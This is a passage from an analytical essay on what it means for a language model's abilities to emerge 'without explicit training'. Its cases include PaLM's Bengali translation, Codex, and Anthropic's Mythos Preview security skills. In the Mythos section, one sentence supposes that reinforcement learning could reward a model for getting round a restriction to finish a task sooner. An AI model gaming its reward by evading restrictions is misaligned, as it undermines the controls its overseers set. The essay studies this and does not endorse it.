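Other evidence suggests that examples close to the test item did matter. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that GPT-3 correctly added 12345678 and 87654321 to get 99999999. It still answered 99999999 when the second number was shortened to 8765432, which makes the correct answer 21111110. The researchers guessed that the model could not calculate and was remembering sums that are common on the internet. They are probably right about this sum, since its digits run up and then down and people like to write it. But memorised answers are unlikely to explain most of the three-digit results.

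Chang and Bergen's survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that language models' success at arithmetic is strongly correlated with how often the numbers involved occur in text. Someone who has mastered column addition does about as well with rare numbers as with common ones. GPT-3 and similar models seem to have had a partial method that worked better with common numbers.

Brown and colleagues were more cautious about another set of tests, in which the model had to restore a distorted word. One example was "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", which should become "succession". GPT-3 got 8% of these right without worked examples and about 67% with a hundred of them in the prompt. Brown and colleagues thought such artificial tasks were unlikely to occur in the pretraining data, but they couldn't confirm it. This seems reasonable for random punctuation but less safe for another of the tasks, unscrambling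 words whose first and last letters stay in place, because a whole paragraph written that way was a popular internet joke in the 2000s.

### The argument over Bengali

The best-known public dispute about untrained abilities was over Bengali. In a keynote speech, Pichai (2022), Google's chief executive, presented PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. The prompt gave it two sample questions in Bengali with answers in Bengali and English. PaLM then correctly named the national song of Bangladesh and, in Bengali, listed popular pizza toppings in New York, a subject on which there is presumably little Bengali text. Pichai said this was impressive because PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English" and nobody had explicitly taught it to translate.

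A stronger version of the claim appeared in April 2023, in the *60 Minutes* broadcast that CSET criticised for its talk of AI systems teaching themselves. In Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*, the narrator says that a Google program adapted on its own to the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then says that after very little prompting it "can now translate all of Bengali".

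Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, looked up the list of languages in Google's paper on PaLM. Bengali made up 0.026% of the training data, BuzzFeed News reported. PaLM's training set had 780 billion tokens, so if the share is of tokens, about 200 million of them were Bengali. Mitchell's explanation was that a model trained on Bengali draws on that training when prompted in Bengali. According to AIwire (2023), she also accused Google of choosing to remain ignorant of what its training data contained.

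Google replied that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. Its spokesperson Jason Post told BuzzFeed News that the company had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages, but not to translate between them or to answer questions. He said the model had learned to do those things "on its own".

This reply replaces the narrator's claim with one like Pichai's, that the training data contained the languages but not translations between them. A month after the broadcast, *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023), an analysis partly by Google's own researchers, showed that this claim was also false. The researchers searched PaLM's training data for translations between English and 44 other languages. They first used a program that labels the language of each token to find passages containing English and another language. Within these passages,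 they used embeddings to compare the meanings of sentences and kept the pairs that were close enough to be translations.

They found more than 30 million translation pairs, including 43,046 for Bengali and English. They concluded that PaLM had seen examples in all 44 languages, so none was "truly zero-shot" for translation. Nobody had added the pairs on purpose; they came from ordinary documents, such as a mathematics abstract in both English and French. In a hand-checked sample of 100 English–French passages, 20 contained translations and another 20 had looser connections, such as a forum thread in which someone asks how to apologise in French for being disorganised. Most of the rest had nothing to do with translation.

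Some of the 43,046 Bengali pairs are surely mistakes, because automatic tools make more errors in languages with less text. Briakou and colleagues tested the French pairs by training an ordinary translation system on 3.3 million of them, and it did almost as well as one trained on the same number from a standard collection. They didn't run this test for Bengali, but Pichai's statement is true only if every one of the Bengali pairs is a mistake.

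PaLM's performance is still impressive despite the count. French had 6.6 million pairs, about 150 times as many as Bengali, but the standard French–English collection has almost 41 million. Showing that the pairs taught PaLM to translate would take an experiment, not just a count.

The linguist Emily Bender asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it. Briakou and colleagues' results partly answer her questions. They had PaLM translate 1,012 sentences from English Wikipedia and scored the translations from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched a reference translation, character by character. With five worked examples in the prompt, PaLM scored 47 for Bengali and 71 for French, although scores for different languages aren't strictly comparable. With no examples and the usual prompt, it scored 28 for Bengali, and a third of its answers weren't in Bengali. PaLM could evidently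 translate into Bengali, but Manyika's description was far too generous.

### The bottom of the ladder

The main objection to the data-level view is that it has no natural standard for how closely a training item must match a task to count as training for it. If only the same item counts, more than 99% of GPT-3's sums were emergent, along with almost every sentence that any model has written for the first time. Accepting looser matches rules out these cases, but if the standard is loosened far enough, no ability counts as emergent.

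A behaviour can lower the training loss only at particular places in the training text, where it helps to predict the next token. If that is enough for the text to count as data for the behaviour, then the data contains evidence for everything that the objective rewards, and the data-level sense becomes the same as the objective-level sense. (The main exception is the unseen combinations of skills in Arora and Goyal's theory.) Definition 3.5 would then apply only to behaviours that didn't help to predict any of the training text, which plainly excludes translation and addition.

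Rogers and Luccioni are vulnerable to this objection because they don't say how close the evidence must be. They ask for proof that the data contained nothing that "could have been the basis" for the model's outputs. The story about the shopper could have been part of the basis for learning to add. On the broadest reading of their test, no useful capability could pass, so searching the data more effectively wouldn't help.

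The best reply is that "in the training data" is too vague unless we say how close a match counts, and that anyone claiming emergence should specify this. "GPT-3 learned to add without being trained to" is too vague to check. Someone with the data can confirm or refute "GPT-3 solved 80% of three-digit additions, and fewer than 1% of them occurred in its training text in either of two common forms", and readers can see from it what remains unknown. On this view, no single standard for a match is the right one. Someone worried about leaked exam questions should look for the same questions and close rewordings of them, while someone who wants to know whether a model can invent a method should look for looser matches.

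The lower rungs are harder to check. A text search can find a given sum, and a pattern search can find most sums with a plus sign. Embeddings extend the search to rewordings, so the method that Rogers and Luccioni said was missing in 2024 now partly exists, at least for models such as Olmo 3 whose data is public. Searching for component skills requires first deciding what the components are, which depends on how the model does the task. For example, explanations of carrying are relevant to a model that adds column by column from the right, but they may be irrelevant to one that estimates the total and works out the last digit separately.

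The Bengali dispute might have been much shorter if each speaker had said which sense of "not explicitly trained" they meant. The training data showed that both the narrator and Pichai were wrong. But searching the data could not disprove Post's statement that PaLM was not trained to translate, if he meant that Google had never set out to teach it.

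## The case that the developers' aims are what count

When developers say they didn't train a model to do something, they usually mean that they weren't trying to give it that ability. Google's reply about Bengali, that it had trained PaLM on many languages but not to translate between them, is a typical example. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes close to saying this outright. It describes emergent abilities as skills that smaller models lacked and that were "not necessarily an explicit target of model training". Only people have targets in this sense, so on this view, whether a model was trained for a skill depends on what its developers were aiming for.

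### Induced or constructed

Bommasani and colleagues draw a related contrast when they define emergent behaviour as "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". A payroll program is explicitly constructed, because a programmer wrote down every step of the calculation. Bommasani and colleagues describe the history of AI as a series of things that programmers stopped writing down. In the 1990s, machine learning algorithms learned how to do a task from examples, but experts still had to write code to pick out the useful features of images and sentences. From about 2010, deep neural networks learned the features as well. With GPT-3, in-context learning also arose from training, without anyone having built it.

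This contrast is about how a behaviour gets into a system, and it doesn't quite match the designer-intent sense. The developers of a cat detector want it to detect cats, but none of them writes down how, so the behaviour is both intended and induced. By Bommasani and colleagues' definition, everything a neural network learns is emergent. CSET draws that conclusion and describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed".

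The developers' intent can distinguish GPT-3's arithmetic from the cat detector's ability to recognise cats, which a definition that covers every ability can't do. Developers can set out to induce a behaviour by choosing text, tasks or rewards, even if they have no idea how to construct it. Whether they have done so varies between capabilities and can change over time.

### How writing programs became a goal

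It changed quickly for computer code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that, in early experiments at OpenAI, GPT-3 wrote simple Python programs from short descriptions of the task. The ability was rudimentary, but they found it exciting "because GPT-3 was not explicitly trained for code generation".

So they trained for it. They collected Python files from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and filtered them down to 159 gigabytes. They then trained GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and called the results Codex. To measure progress, they wrote 164 programming problems by hand, because solutions to many published problems were already on GitHub, and counted a problem as solved only if the program passed automatic tests. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of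 the problems with one attempt at each, while a GPT model of the same size without the extra training solved none. Further training on correct, self-contained functions, the kind of code the problems required, raised the score to 37.7%.

GPT-3 and Codex both learned by predicting the next token. In the objective-level sense, both were trained to write code wherever their training text included it. In the data-level sense, they differ mainly in how much code they saw. The designer-intent sense is the only one in which Codex was explicitly trained to write code and GPT-3 was not.

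GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, falls somewhere in between. GitHub code made up 8% of its training data, and it solved 11.4% of the problems, about as many as a Codex model a twentieth of its size. Whoever included the code presumably wanted the model to learn some programming, along with many other things, so intent evidently comes in degrees.

By 2026 the intent was clear. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) presents a model that the company built above all to write, review and run software, and early versions of it helped OpenAI's engineers debug its own training. GPT-3 could also write a program from a description, though far less well, but no developer would now call this a skill that a leading model picked up without training.

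### What Anthropic said about Mythos Preview

The most prominent recent claim of this kind concerns computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and released it only to a small number of partners, because it was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote for the company that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and called them "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

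The statement is probably false in the objective-level sense. Many web pages show faulty code before explaining the fault or giving a corrected version, and a model that can detect the fault will predict the rest of the page better. Next-token prediction therefore rewards at least some skill in security.

It also wasn't the only training signal. In the model's system card, which describes its training, tests and risks, Anthropic mentions "substantial post-training". An undated job advertisement, Anthropic's *Research Engineer*, credits the company's reinforcement learning team with a significant effect on its models' autonomy, coding and reasoning, the same three areas that Carlini and colleagues name. For reinforcement learning, the objective-level question is whether a behaviour raises the reward. If the model had to repair programs until they passed their tests, noticing faults raised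 the reward. If it could finish a task sooner by getting round a restriction, training rewarded that too, whether or not anyone wanted it to.

On the data-level sense, Carlini and colleagues argue that Mythos Preview can't have been recalling the flaws it found from its training text, because nobody had known about them. One had sat in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD's code is public, so the model may well have read the faulty lines, but without anyone pointing out what was wrong with them. The argument is convincing, but it rules out only the top rung of the ladder of evidence used earlier for addition, where the training text contains the same item. The text could still have contained thousands of reports of similar mistakes in other programs. Outsiders can't check, because the system card describes the data only as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets,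 and text generated by other models.

Anthropic's statement most naturally refers to its aims, and it is also most likely to be true if it does. The company's record complicates that reading, though. In its 2025 post, Anthropic called the security skills of its earlier models "byproducts" of developing useful assistants, apparently meaning that nobody had aimed at them. But for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it had assigned a small research team to make the model better at finding and patching flaws, while avoiding improvements that clearly favoured attackers. The job advertisement is for a team that builds reinforcement learning tasks in defensive security and delivers them into "production training runs".

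Neither source shows that Mythos Preview had such training. If it did, the truth of the statement depends on what "these capabilities" covers. The passage before it is mostly about exploiting flaws, so Anthropic may have meant only that. It could then have trained the model to find and fix flaws without contradicting itself. But Carlini and colleagues then say that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting. Someone who deliberately trains one of two skills that improve together can truthfully say they didn't aim at the other, but that is a rather weak defence.

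*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post that describes itself as highly speculative and written without inside information, argues instead that Anthropic probably trained the model directly on security tasks by reinforcement learning. A program can easily check whether an attack has worked, so such tasks suit this kind of training, and Anthropic could have adapted the tests it already used in its safety audits. The post also notes that the gains were huge in security, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas, whereas more pretraining usually brings broad, modest gains.

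The argument from the pattern of gains is weaker than it seems. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about 1% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time completes about 54%. General improvement can therefore look like a spike in any field where tasks have many steps and a single error is enough to fail. The post also says Anthropic never stated where the capabilities came from, but Carlini and colleagues did. An explicit denial from people who know how the model was made is better evidence than an outsider's inference, even if it isn't clear how much they were denying.

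### Aimed at, foreseen and unforeseen

Saying that developers didn't aim at a capability leaves open whether they saw it coming. It helps to separate three grades of intent.

Developers *aim at* a capability when they choose data, tasks or rewards in order to produce it. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex, which it described in February 2026 as the first model it had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities".

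A capability can also be *foreseen but not aimed at*. Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) had reported three jumps in a row on one of its main security tests. OpenAI attributed them to general improvements in its models, which "translate to capability jumps in specialized domains such as cybersecurity". The company expected this to continue, and was planning as though each new model could reach the "High" level of security skill in its safety framework. Similarly, a school for locksmiths doesn't set out to train burglars, but it can foresee that a former pupil might be good at burglary.

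Finally, a capability can be *unforeseen*. GPT-3's in-context learning is a doubtful example, since OpenAI's researchers had expected it to grow with the size of the model. GPT-3's ability to write simple programs may be a better one. Chen and colleagues say that an early investigation revealed it, and don't mention having expected it.

Developers can even try to reduce a capability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 later in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's security skills. The Chinese company Moonshot later removed cyberattack material from a model's training data to limit misuse. Any security skill that remains in such a model is there despite its developers' efforts, which is a much stronger claim than saying they never thought about it.

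Mythos Preview seems to belong mostly in the middle grade. Anthropic had written in 2025 that Claude "develops cyber-related skills as it generally improves", so some improvement in security was no surprise. It is harder to tell whether the company expected so much. Carlini and colleagues quote Anthropic's remark from a month earlier that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". But that remark was about the older model, and staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. According to the system card, early signs in training pointed to very strong general capabilities, and the "striking leap" in security showed up in testing. This suggests that Anthropic foresaw the kind of capability but not its extent.

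### Skills that nobody tests for

The grades matter because developers who aim at a capability nearly always measure it. Chen and colleagues needed their 164 problems to find out whether Codex was working. A team has no such reason to test for a skill it isn't trying to produce, and, as CSET points out, nobody can predict capabilities they didn't think to measure.

Rogers and Luccioni give an example of how much planning helps researchers predict a model's performance. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power, but its researchers knew in advance which results they wanted to predict and had worked to make the training predictable. On an unplanned set of tests, other researchers sometimes couldn't extrapolate even from models trained with half the computing power.

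Good tests also take time to build. CSET notes that after the release of GPT-4, it took almost a year to develop and run trials of whether the model could help people plan biological attacks. If no one expects a dangerous skill, that work begins only after the model is in use. CSET's example, written well before Mythos Preview existed, was a model that suddenly became able to find and exploit critical software flaws.

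When such a model did arrive, tests for it already existed. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had tracked the security skills of AI models since 2023, starting with questions in a chat window and working up to simulated attacks with many steps. Testers can look for a capability once somebody has thought of it, even if no developer has aimed at it. The argument from foresight is therefore strong for unforeseen capabilities and much weaker for those that developers foresaw but didn't aim at. When a developer says "we did not explicitly train" a model to do something, anyone worried about dangerous surprises needs to know whether the developer means that it didn't foresee the capability or only that it didn't aim at it.

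### An objection from chess

Rogers and Luccioni criticize definitions that depend on what developers had in mind, such as their Definition 3.6, which calls a property emergent if the developers were unaware of it. They point out that ChatGPT could produce plausible but often illegal chess moves, as one would expect given how many chess transcripts are on the web. If emergence only means that the developers didn't know about such material, they write, training a language model is "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web".

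Their definition is narrower than the designer-intent sense because it leaves out capabilities that developers foresaw but didn't aim for. But the objection applies to both. Suppose two companies train identical models on identical text, one hoping its model will learn chess and the other never thinking about chess. The trained models will be identical and make the same chess moves, but in the designer-intent sense only one was trained to play chess.

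Something similar can happen with real models. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that people sceptical of the excitement about Mythos Preview pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did about as well on a range of security tests. By then OpenAI had trained at least one model directly to find software flaws, while Anthropic said it hadn't explicitly trained Mythos Preview for its security capabilities. Nobody could tell from the scores what either company was aiming for.

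All of this is right about the models. Developers' aims affect a model only through the data, tasks and rewards they choose. Codex got better at programming because it was trained on 159 gigabytes of Python. Someone who wants to know whether ChatGPT had learned the rules of chess or was imitating transcripts should look at its moves and its training text, and ignore OpenAI's aims.

But some questions are about developers. One is how far to trust their forecasts, and it helps to know how often their models have surprised them. Another is what to hold them responsible for. The three grades help answer this, because people generally judge someone who aimed at a harm more severely than someone who merely foresaw it, and both more severely than someone who could not have known.

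People are also blamed for failing to foresee what they should have. For regulatory purposes, the Anthropic system card defines catastrophic risks as "foreseeable and material risks of large-scale harm", which covers dangers that a developer overlooked but could have predicted. On this view, the chess example is more a criticism of developers than a reason to drop the designer-intent sense. A company that had looked at its training text would have found the chess games and could have guessed that the model would try to play. Margaret Mitchell criticized Google over Bengali on much the same grounds.

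A harder problem is that aims can be very broad. OpenAI presents GPT-5.3-Codex as able to handle almost any work that people in software and other professions do on a computer. If that counts as an aim, OpenAI aimed at security research, bookkeeping and probably chess, and the model could have picked up hardly any useful skill unintentionally. The other two senses have the same problem if their standards are loose enough. The remedy is to count a capability as aimed at only if the developers chose particular data, tasks or rewards with that capability in mind.

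Developers could check their own records to see what they intended, but everyone else has to rely on announcements and job advertisements. Companies also have reasons to slant how they describe their intentions. A skill that nobody taught sounds more impressive and makes the developer look less responsible for it, while "directly trained" is a selling point for customers who want the skill. Anthropic could settle most of the doubt about its statement by saying whether any of Mythos Preview's training tasks involved security and, if so, whether the model had to find flaws, fix them or exploit them.

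## Whether rewarding a behaviour is enough to produce it

The disputes about PaLM and Mythos Preview were about where abilities the models already had, translating and exploiting software flaws, came from. The objective-level view also implies that a model should gain a skill it lacks if the skill helps to predict text and training pushes the loss down far enough. At the exact minimum the model must have the skill, because the decomposition of the loss includes every context that occurs in the training distribution. But real models stop short of the minimum, so we need to know how much a model can still lack when its loss is low.

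### How much a low loss can hide

Suppose a model's loss is within *e* nats of the minimum, and the contexts in which some task comes up make up a fraction *f* of the text. The excess *e* is the average divergence over all contexts. Since divergence is never negative, the task's contexts can't account for more than the whole excess:

f × (average divergence on the task) ≤ e

average divergence on the task ≤ e/f

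If *e* is 0.01 nats and the task accounts for one token in 4,000, the bound is 40 nats per token. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have a loss of only 11.5 nats, so a bound of 40 guarantees nothing about performance on the task. To guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1 nats on the task, the overall excess would have to be at most 0.000025 nats.

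Language models are far from that. By the scaling law that Arora and Goyal used, even an infinitely large model would have an excess of about 0.18 nats after training on a trillion tokens. If the formula held that far, reducing the excess to 0.000025 nats would take about 6 × 10²⁵ tokens.

The bound describes the worst case, a model that is perfect at everything except one task. If the excess were spread evenly over the text, the divergence on the task would be only 0.01 nats. Counting missing skills may be more useful. The rare skill discussed earlier lowered the loss by 0.00025 nats, so a model with an excess of 0.01 nats could completely lack 40 such skills. The same excess could also come from slightly wrong probabilities for commas, and we can't tell which from the loss alone.

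Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, use similar arithmetic to prove that a predictor can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still fail to learn from the examples in long enough prompts. They start with a simplified kind of text for which earlier researchers had proved that a perfect predictor does learn from such examples. They then alter the predictor only on prompts that consist of *n* worked examples and a new question, making the two likeliest answers almost equally probable, with the wrong one slightly ahead. This adds at most about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss on each such prompt, and the prompts become exponentially rarer as *n* grows, so the increase in overall loss shrinks towards zero.

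The proof shows only that such a predictor exists, and training might never produce it. GPT-3 did learn from examples, and Reizinger and colleagues conclude that something besides the loss must explain why. They attribute it to inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

### Prompts with probability zero

If a context never occurs in the training distribution, *f* is zero and there is no bound. Two models can have the same loss and respond to such a prompt in completely different ways. Their responses depend on how they generalise from other contexts.

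Reizinger and colleagues demonstrated this by training small transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models, on strings such as "aaabbb". These strings obey two rules: they have equal numbers of a's and b's, and an a never follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it can't occur in the training text. A model could still obey the first rule by adding two b's.

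Only five of the 256 possible eight-letter prompts can begin a valid string. The researchers tested what the models did with the other 251. They also gave some models extra training on these impossible prompts, either to follow the matching rule or to break it.

| Training | Loss on valid strings (nats) | Impossible prompts completed with matching numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
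| With extra training to break the rule | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With extra training to keep the rule | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses differ by at most 0.0024 nats, while the success rate ranges from 0% to 83%. This is less surprising given that the extra training rewarded or penalised the behaviour being measured. The two rows with extra training show which success rates are compatible with a low loss, and only the first row in the table shows the result of ordinary training. The ordinary loss did not favour matching the letters after an impossible prompt, but the models still did so nearly half the time, so the behaviour was a by-product. The rate varied from 34% to 63% across 20 runs that differed only in their random starting point.

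Few contexts in natural language have a probability of exactly zero, because people write all sorts of things. Reizinger and colleagues consider extremely rare prompts more realistic. For such prompts, the *e*/*f* bound exists but is far too large to be useful.

### Equal losses, equal scores

None of this shows that real models with the same loss differ much. The best evidence that they don't comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on different amounts of the same mixture of English and Chinese text, using the same architecture and the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens).

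The researchers trained three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens. They saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks, including trivia, reading comprehension, school and professional exams, and mathematical word problems. When they plotted the scores against the loss, the points for all three sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large one that reached the same loss sooner. On ten of the benchmarks, the rank correlation between loss and score was stronger than −0.94, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always came with a higher score. On the other two, both collections of exam questions, it was about −0.8.

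On the exams and word problems, models of all three sizes scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved steadily. Scoring the exams by the probability the model assigned to the right answer, instead of by whether it picked that answer, didn't remove this threshold. Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that models with a higher loss lack and models with a lower loss have.

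They didn't take this result for granted, because the loss on a test answer isn't the same as the average loss on the training text. When a prompt is unlike anything in that text, the test loss depends on how the model generalises. Their results suggest that, with the text and architecture fixed, training reduces different parts of the excess loss in much the same order regardless of model size. If so, the loss indicates how far training has progressed.

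Loss can track a model's skills without causing them. The results don't show that a model would gain the same skills if some other method lowered its loss by the same amount. Du and colleagues list architectures and training algorithms among the factors they hadn't considered. They did check published results for Meta's LLaMA models, which used different text and a slightly different architecture, and most of those also fell on a single curve. The exception was the largest LLaMA model early in training, which scored worse than smaller models with the same loss.

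### Equal losses, different scores

Later experiments changed some of what Du and colleagues had held fixed. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a network of 64 wide layers with one of 256 narrow layers, trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide network had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on downstream tests, which measure performance on particular tasks. *Nexus* (2026) changes the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into adjustments of the weights, and reports better downstream results at nearly the same loss. *Nexus* doesn't highlight differences in loss of 0.01 or less, which is sensible for judging overall prediction, but a difference of 0.01 nats is enough to hide the 40 missing skills in the earlier example.

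The best-known earlier study is Liu, Xie and colleagues' *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022). They used artificial text so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss, and trained models to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a sentence. One of the classifier's tasks was to identify a grammatical category in the sentence's structure.

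An ordinary model with 235 million parameters reached a loss of 3.204, and the classifier's accuracy on that task was 49.2%. A second model, trained with an added objective meant to make the classifier less accurate, had almost the same loss, 3.206, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 42.3%. A hypothetical model whose activations were the correct probabilities had the lowest possible loss, 3.196, and the classifier's accuracy was lowest there too, at 39.7%.

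Liu, Xie and colleagues explain the difference by flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Many settings of the weights can give the same loss. Training adjusts the weights using small random batches of text, so the weights keep moving even when the loss has stopped falling. The researchers prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the weights then drift towards flatter settings. In their experiments, flatter models gave better results. The loss curved more than twice as sharply for the spoiled model as for the ordinary one, by their measure.

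Du and colleagues reply that this theory applies only close to the minimum loss, which large language models are still far from, and that it concerns models after further training on a task. The second point is more important. Two models that give the correct probabilities in every context will respond in the same way to any prompt from the training distribution, but they can still differ in how easily a classifier or further training can use their internal representations. This difference affects how readily they learn something new, which is separate from what they can already do when prompted.

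*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) gives a modern example. Weight decay is a training setting that shrinks a model's weights a little at each step. With the usual amount, a model with a billion parameters reached a loss of 2.6088. Models trained with three and ten times as much had higher losses, 2.6208 and 2.7064, but did noticeably better after fine-tuning (further training on particular tasks). This matters when choosing a model to train further, but it doesn't show that the model with the lowest loss was less capable before fine-tuning.

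### The luck of the starting weights

Two training runs with the same text, architecture and optimiser can still start from different random weights. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested how much this matters. They took a trained model with half a billion parameters, replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random ones, and trained it further on a mixture of 90% news text and 10% multiple-choice exam questions. They repeated this 80 times with different random weights.

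The resulting models fell into two groups. Some scored 25% or more on new questions, so they had at least learned to answer with one of the four letters. Others scored close to zero because they couldn't produce a valid answer. Both groups' losses on the training text clustered smoothly around a single value, without a similar split.

The training text included exam questions in every run, so answering in the right format always lowered the loss, but some runs still failed to learn the format. Nearly every run failed when exam questions made up only 5% of the mixture, and every run learned the format when they made up more than 20%. A model three times the size learned it in every run when exam questions made up 10%.

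Zhao and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training questions fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, and a simpler rule based on word order. When tested on sentences where the rules gave different answers, most of the larger models got every sentence right, but a few got every one wrong. No training question had shown which rule was correct, so this is another case of prompts to which the loss doesn't apply.

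The exam experiment started from a partly scrambled model, which isn't how developers normally train. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a similar effect of chance in ordinary pretraining. They studied Pythia, a family of openly released models, with ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to finish a list of numbers that had already appeared in the prompt. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten runs learned to do this. At smaller sizes, some runs never did, and the others learned it at very different times. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

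The difficulty seems to lie in attention, the mechanism that determines how much a transformer draws on each earlier token. To finish a repeated list, the model has to locate the list's first occurrence and use what came next there. Baherwani and colleagues took two saved versions of a model, one from just before it could do a task and one from just after. They transferred the attention patterns of 16 components from the later version to the earlier one, without changing the earlier one's weights. This recovered most of the later version's performance, so the earlier version had lacked little besides the right attention patterns.

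One of their artificial tasks shows that even a large reward can fail. Each text consisted of 16 random bits followed by 16 more. Each later bit had its own fixed set of eight earlier bits, and was 1 if an odd number of them were 1s. A model that can't work out the later bits has to guess them, which gives a loss of ln 2 nats on each and adds about 0.35 nats to the average loss. Learning the task would therefore reduce the average loss about 1,400 times as much as learning the rare skill in the earlier example. Yet after 10,000 training steps, a transformer had made almost no progress. When the researchers biased its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps.

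Part of the reason must be that partial progress on this task earns no reward. Someone who knows seven of the eight relevant bits still has only an even chance of guessing the result. Training works by making small adjustments that each reduce the loss a little, and here almost no small adjustment helps. The reward was large and present in every text, and the network could use the right pattern once it had help finding it, but ordinary training didn't find it in the time available.

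### A regular order of learning

Given the role of chance, it is surprising that models learned Liu and colleagues' 91 small tasks in such a similar order. Their implicit curriculum hypothesis is that this order is stable across models. The rank correlation between pairs of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. It was lowest between a 13-billion-parameter Olmo model and a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which differ in size, training text and age, and highest between two Olmo models.

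The hypothesis also implies that models learn a chained task no earlier than either of its components. This held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 others, models learned the chained task before one component, and in three they learned it before both. All three involved picking out the first letter of a word, which may be hard for a model that receives whole words as single tokens.

Even with these correlations, luck could strongly affect when a run learns a particular task. The tasks differ so much in difficulty that a run could learn one much later than usual without changing the overall order much. The researchers tested the models only about every 20 billion tokens, which hides smaller differences in timing. They also put all the tasks a model never learned together at the end of its list, so two models that failed at the same tasks counted as agreeing about them. This probably raises the correlation,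 although shared failures are also a regularity. For instance, chained tasks that involved reversing a word usually stayed at zero throughout training. Reversed words appear in puzzles and computer code, so the objective presumably rewarded the skill slightly.

Some of this regularity may come from skills that depend on one another. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on an invented language with its own grammar and limits on which properties each thing could have. For example, a man could walk but a telephone couldn't. Training included narrower tasks from the start, but the models improved little at them until they had learned the grammar and limits the tasks depended on. Performance then suddenly began to improve. Small models failed to learn Huang and colleagues' planted tasks for a different reason. They forgot what they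 had learned from one example before they saw the next.

### How far the findings conflict

Most of these results are compatible because they were obtained under different conditions. Du and colleagues found that the loss predicts scores among models trained on the same text with the same tokenizer and architecture. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* and *Nexus* changed the architecture or the optimiser, so they show where that finding stops applying without contradicting it. Liu, Xie and colleagues measured what a classifier could extract from models close to the minimum loss. Reizinger and colleagues used prompts that were rare or impossible in training, and the loss should do little to determine how a model responds to those.

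The experiments with different starting weights are harder to reconcile with Du and colleagues' results, but part of the difference comes from how the researchers measured ability. Baherwani and colleagues tested single prompts, while Du and colleagues used large collections of questions. Two runs that learn different rare skills could answer different questions correctly and still get similar average scores and losses.

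The findings conflict near the threshold. Du and colleagues found that exam scores rise above chance at a particular loss, whatever the model's size. Zhao and colleagues used questions from one of the same exams and found that, among models with similar losses, some learned to answer in the right format and others didn't. Du and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and amount of text, so their comparison couldn't have revealed this split. But Zhao and colleagues used a small, partly scrambled model and barely enough exam questions, conditions in which luck would matter most. It seems likely that the loss determines the odds that a model learns a skill, and that larger models are almost certain to learn common skills. Nobody has checked this by training dozens of leading models from different starting weights, which would be extremely expensive. Baherwani and colleagues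 leave open whether their results extend to larger models and more sophisticated skills.

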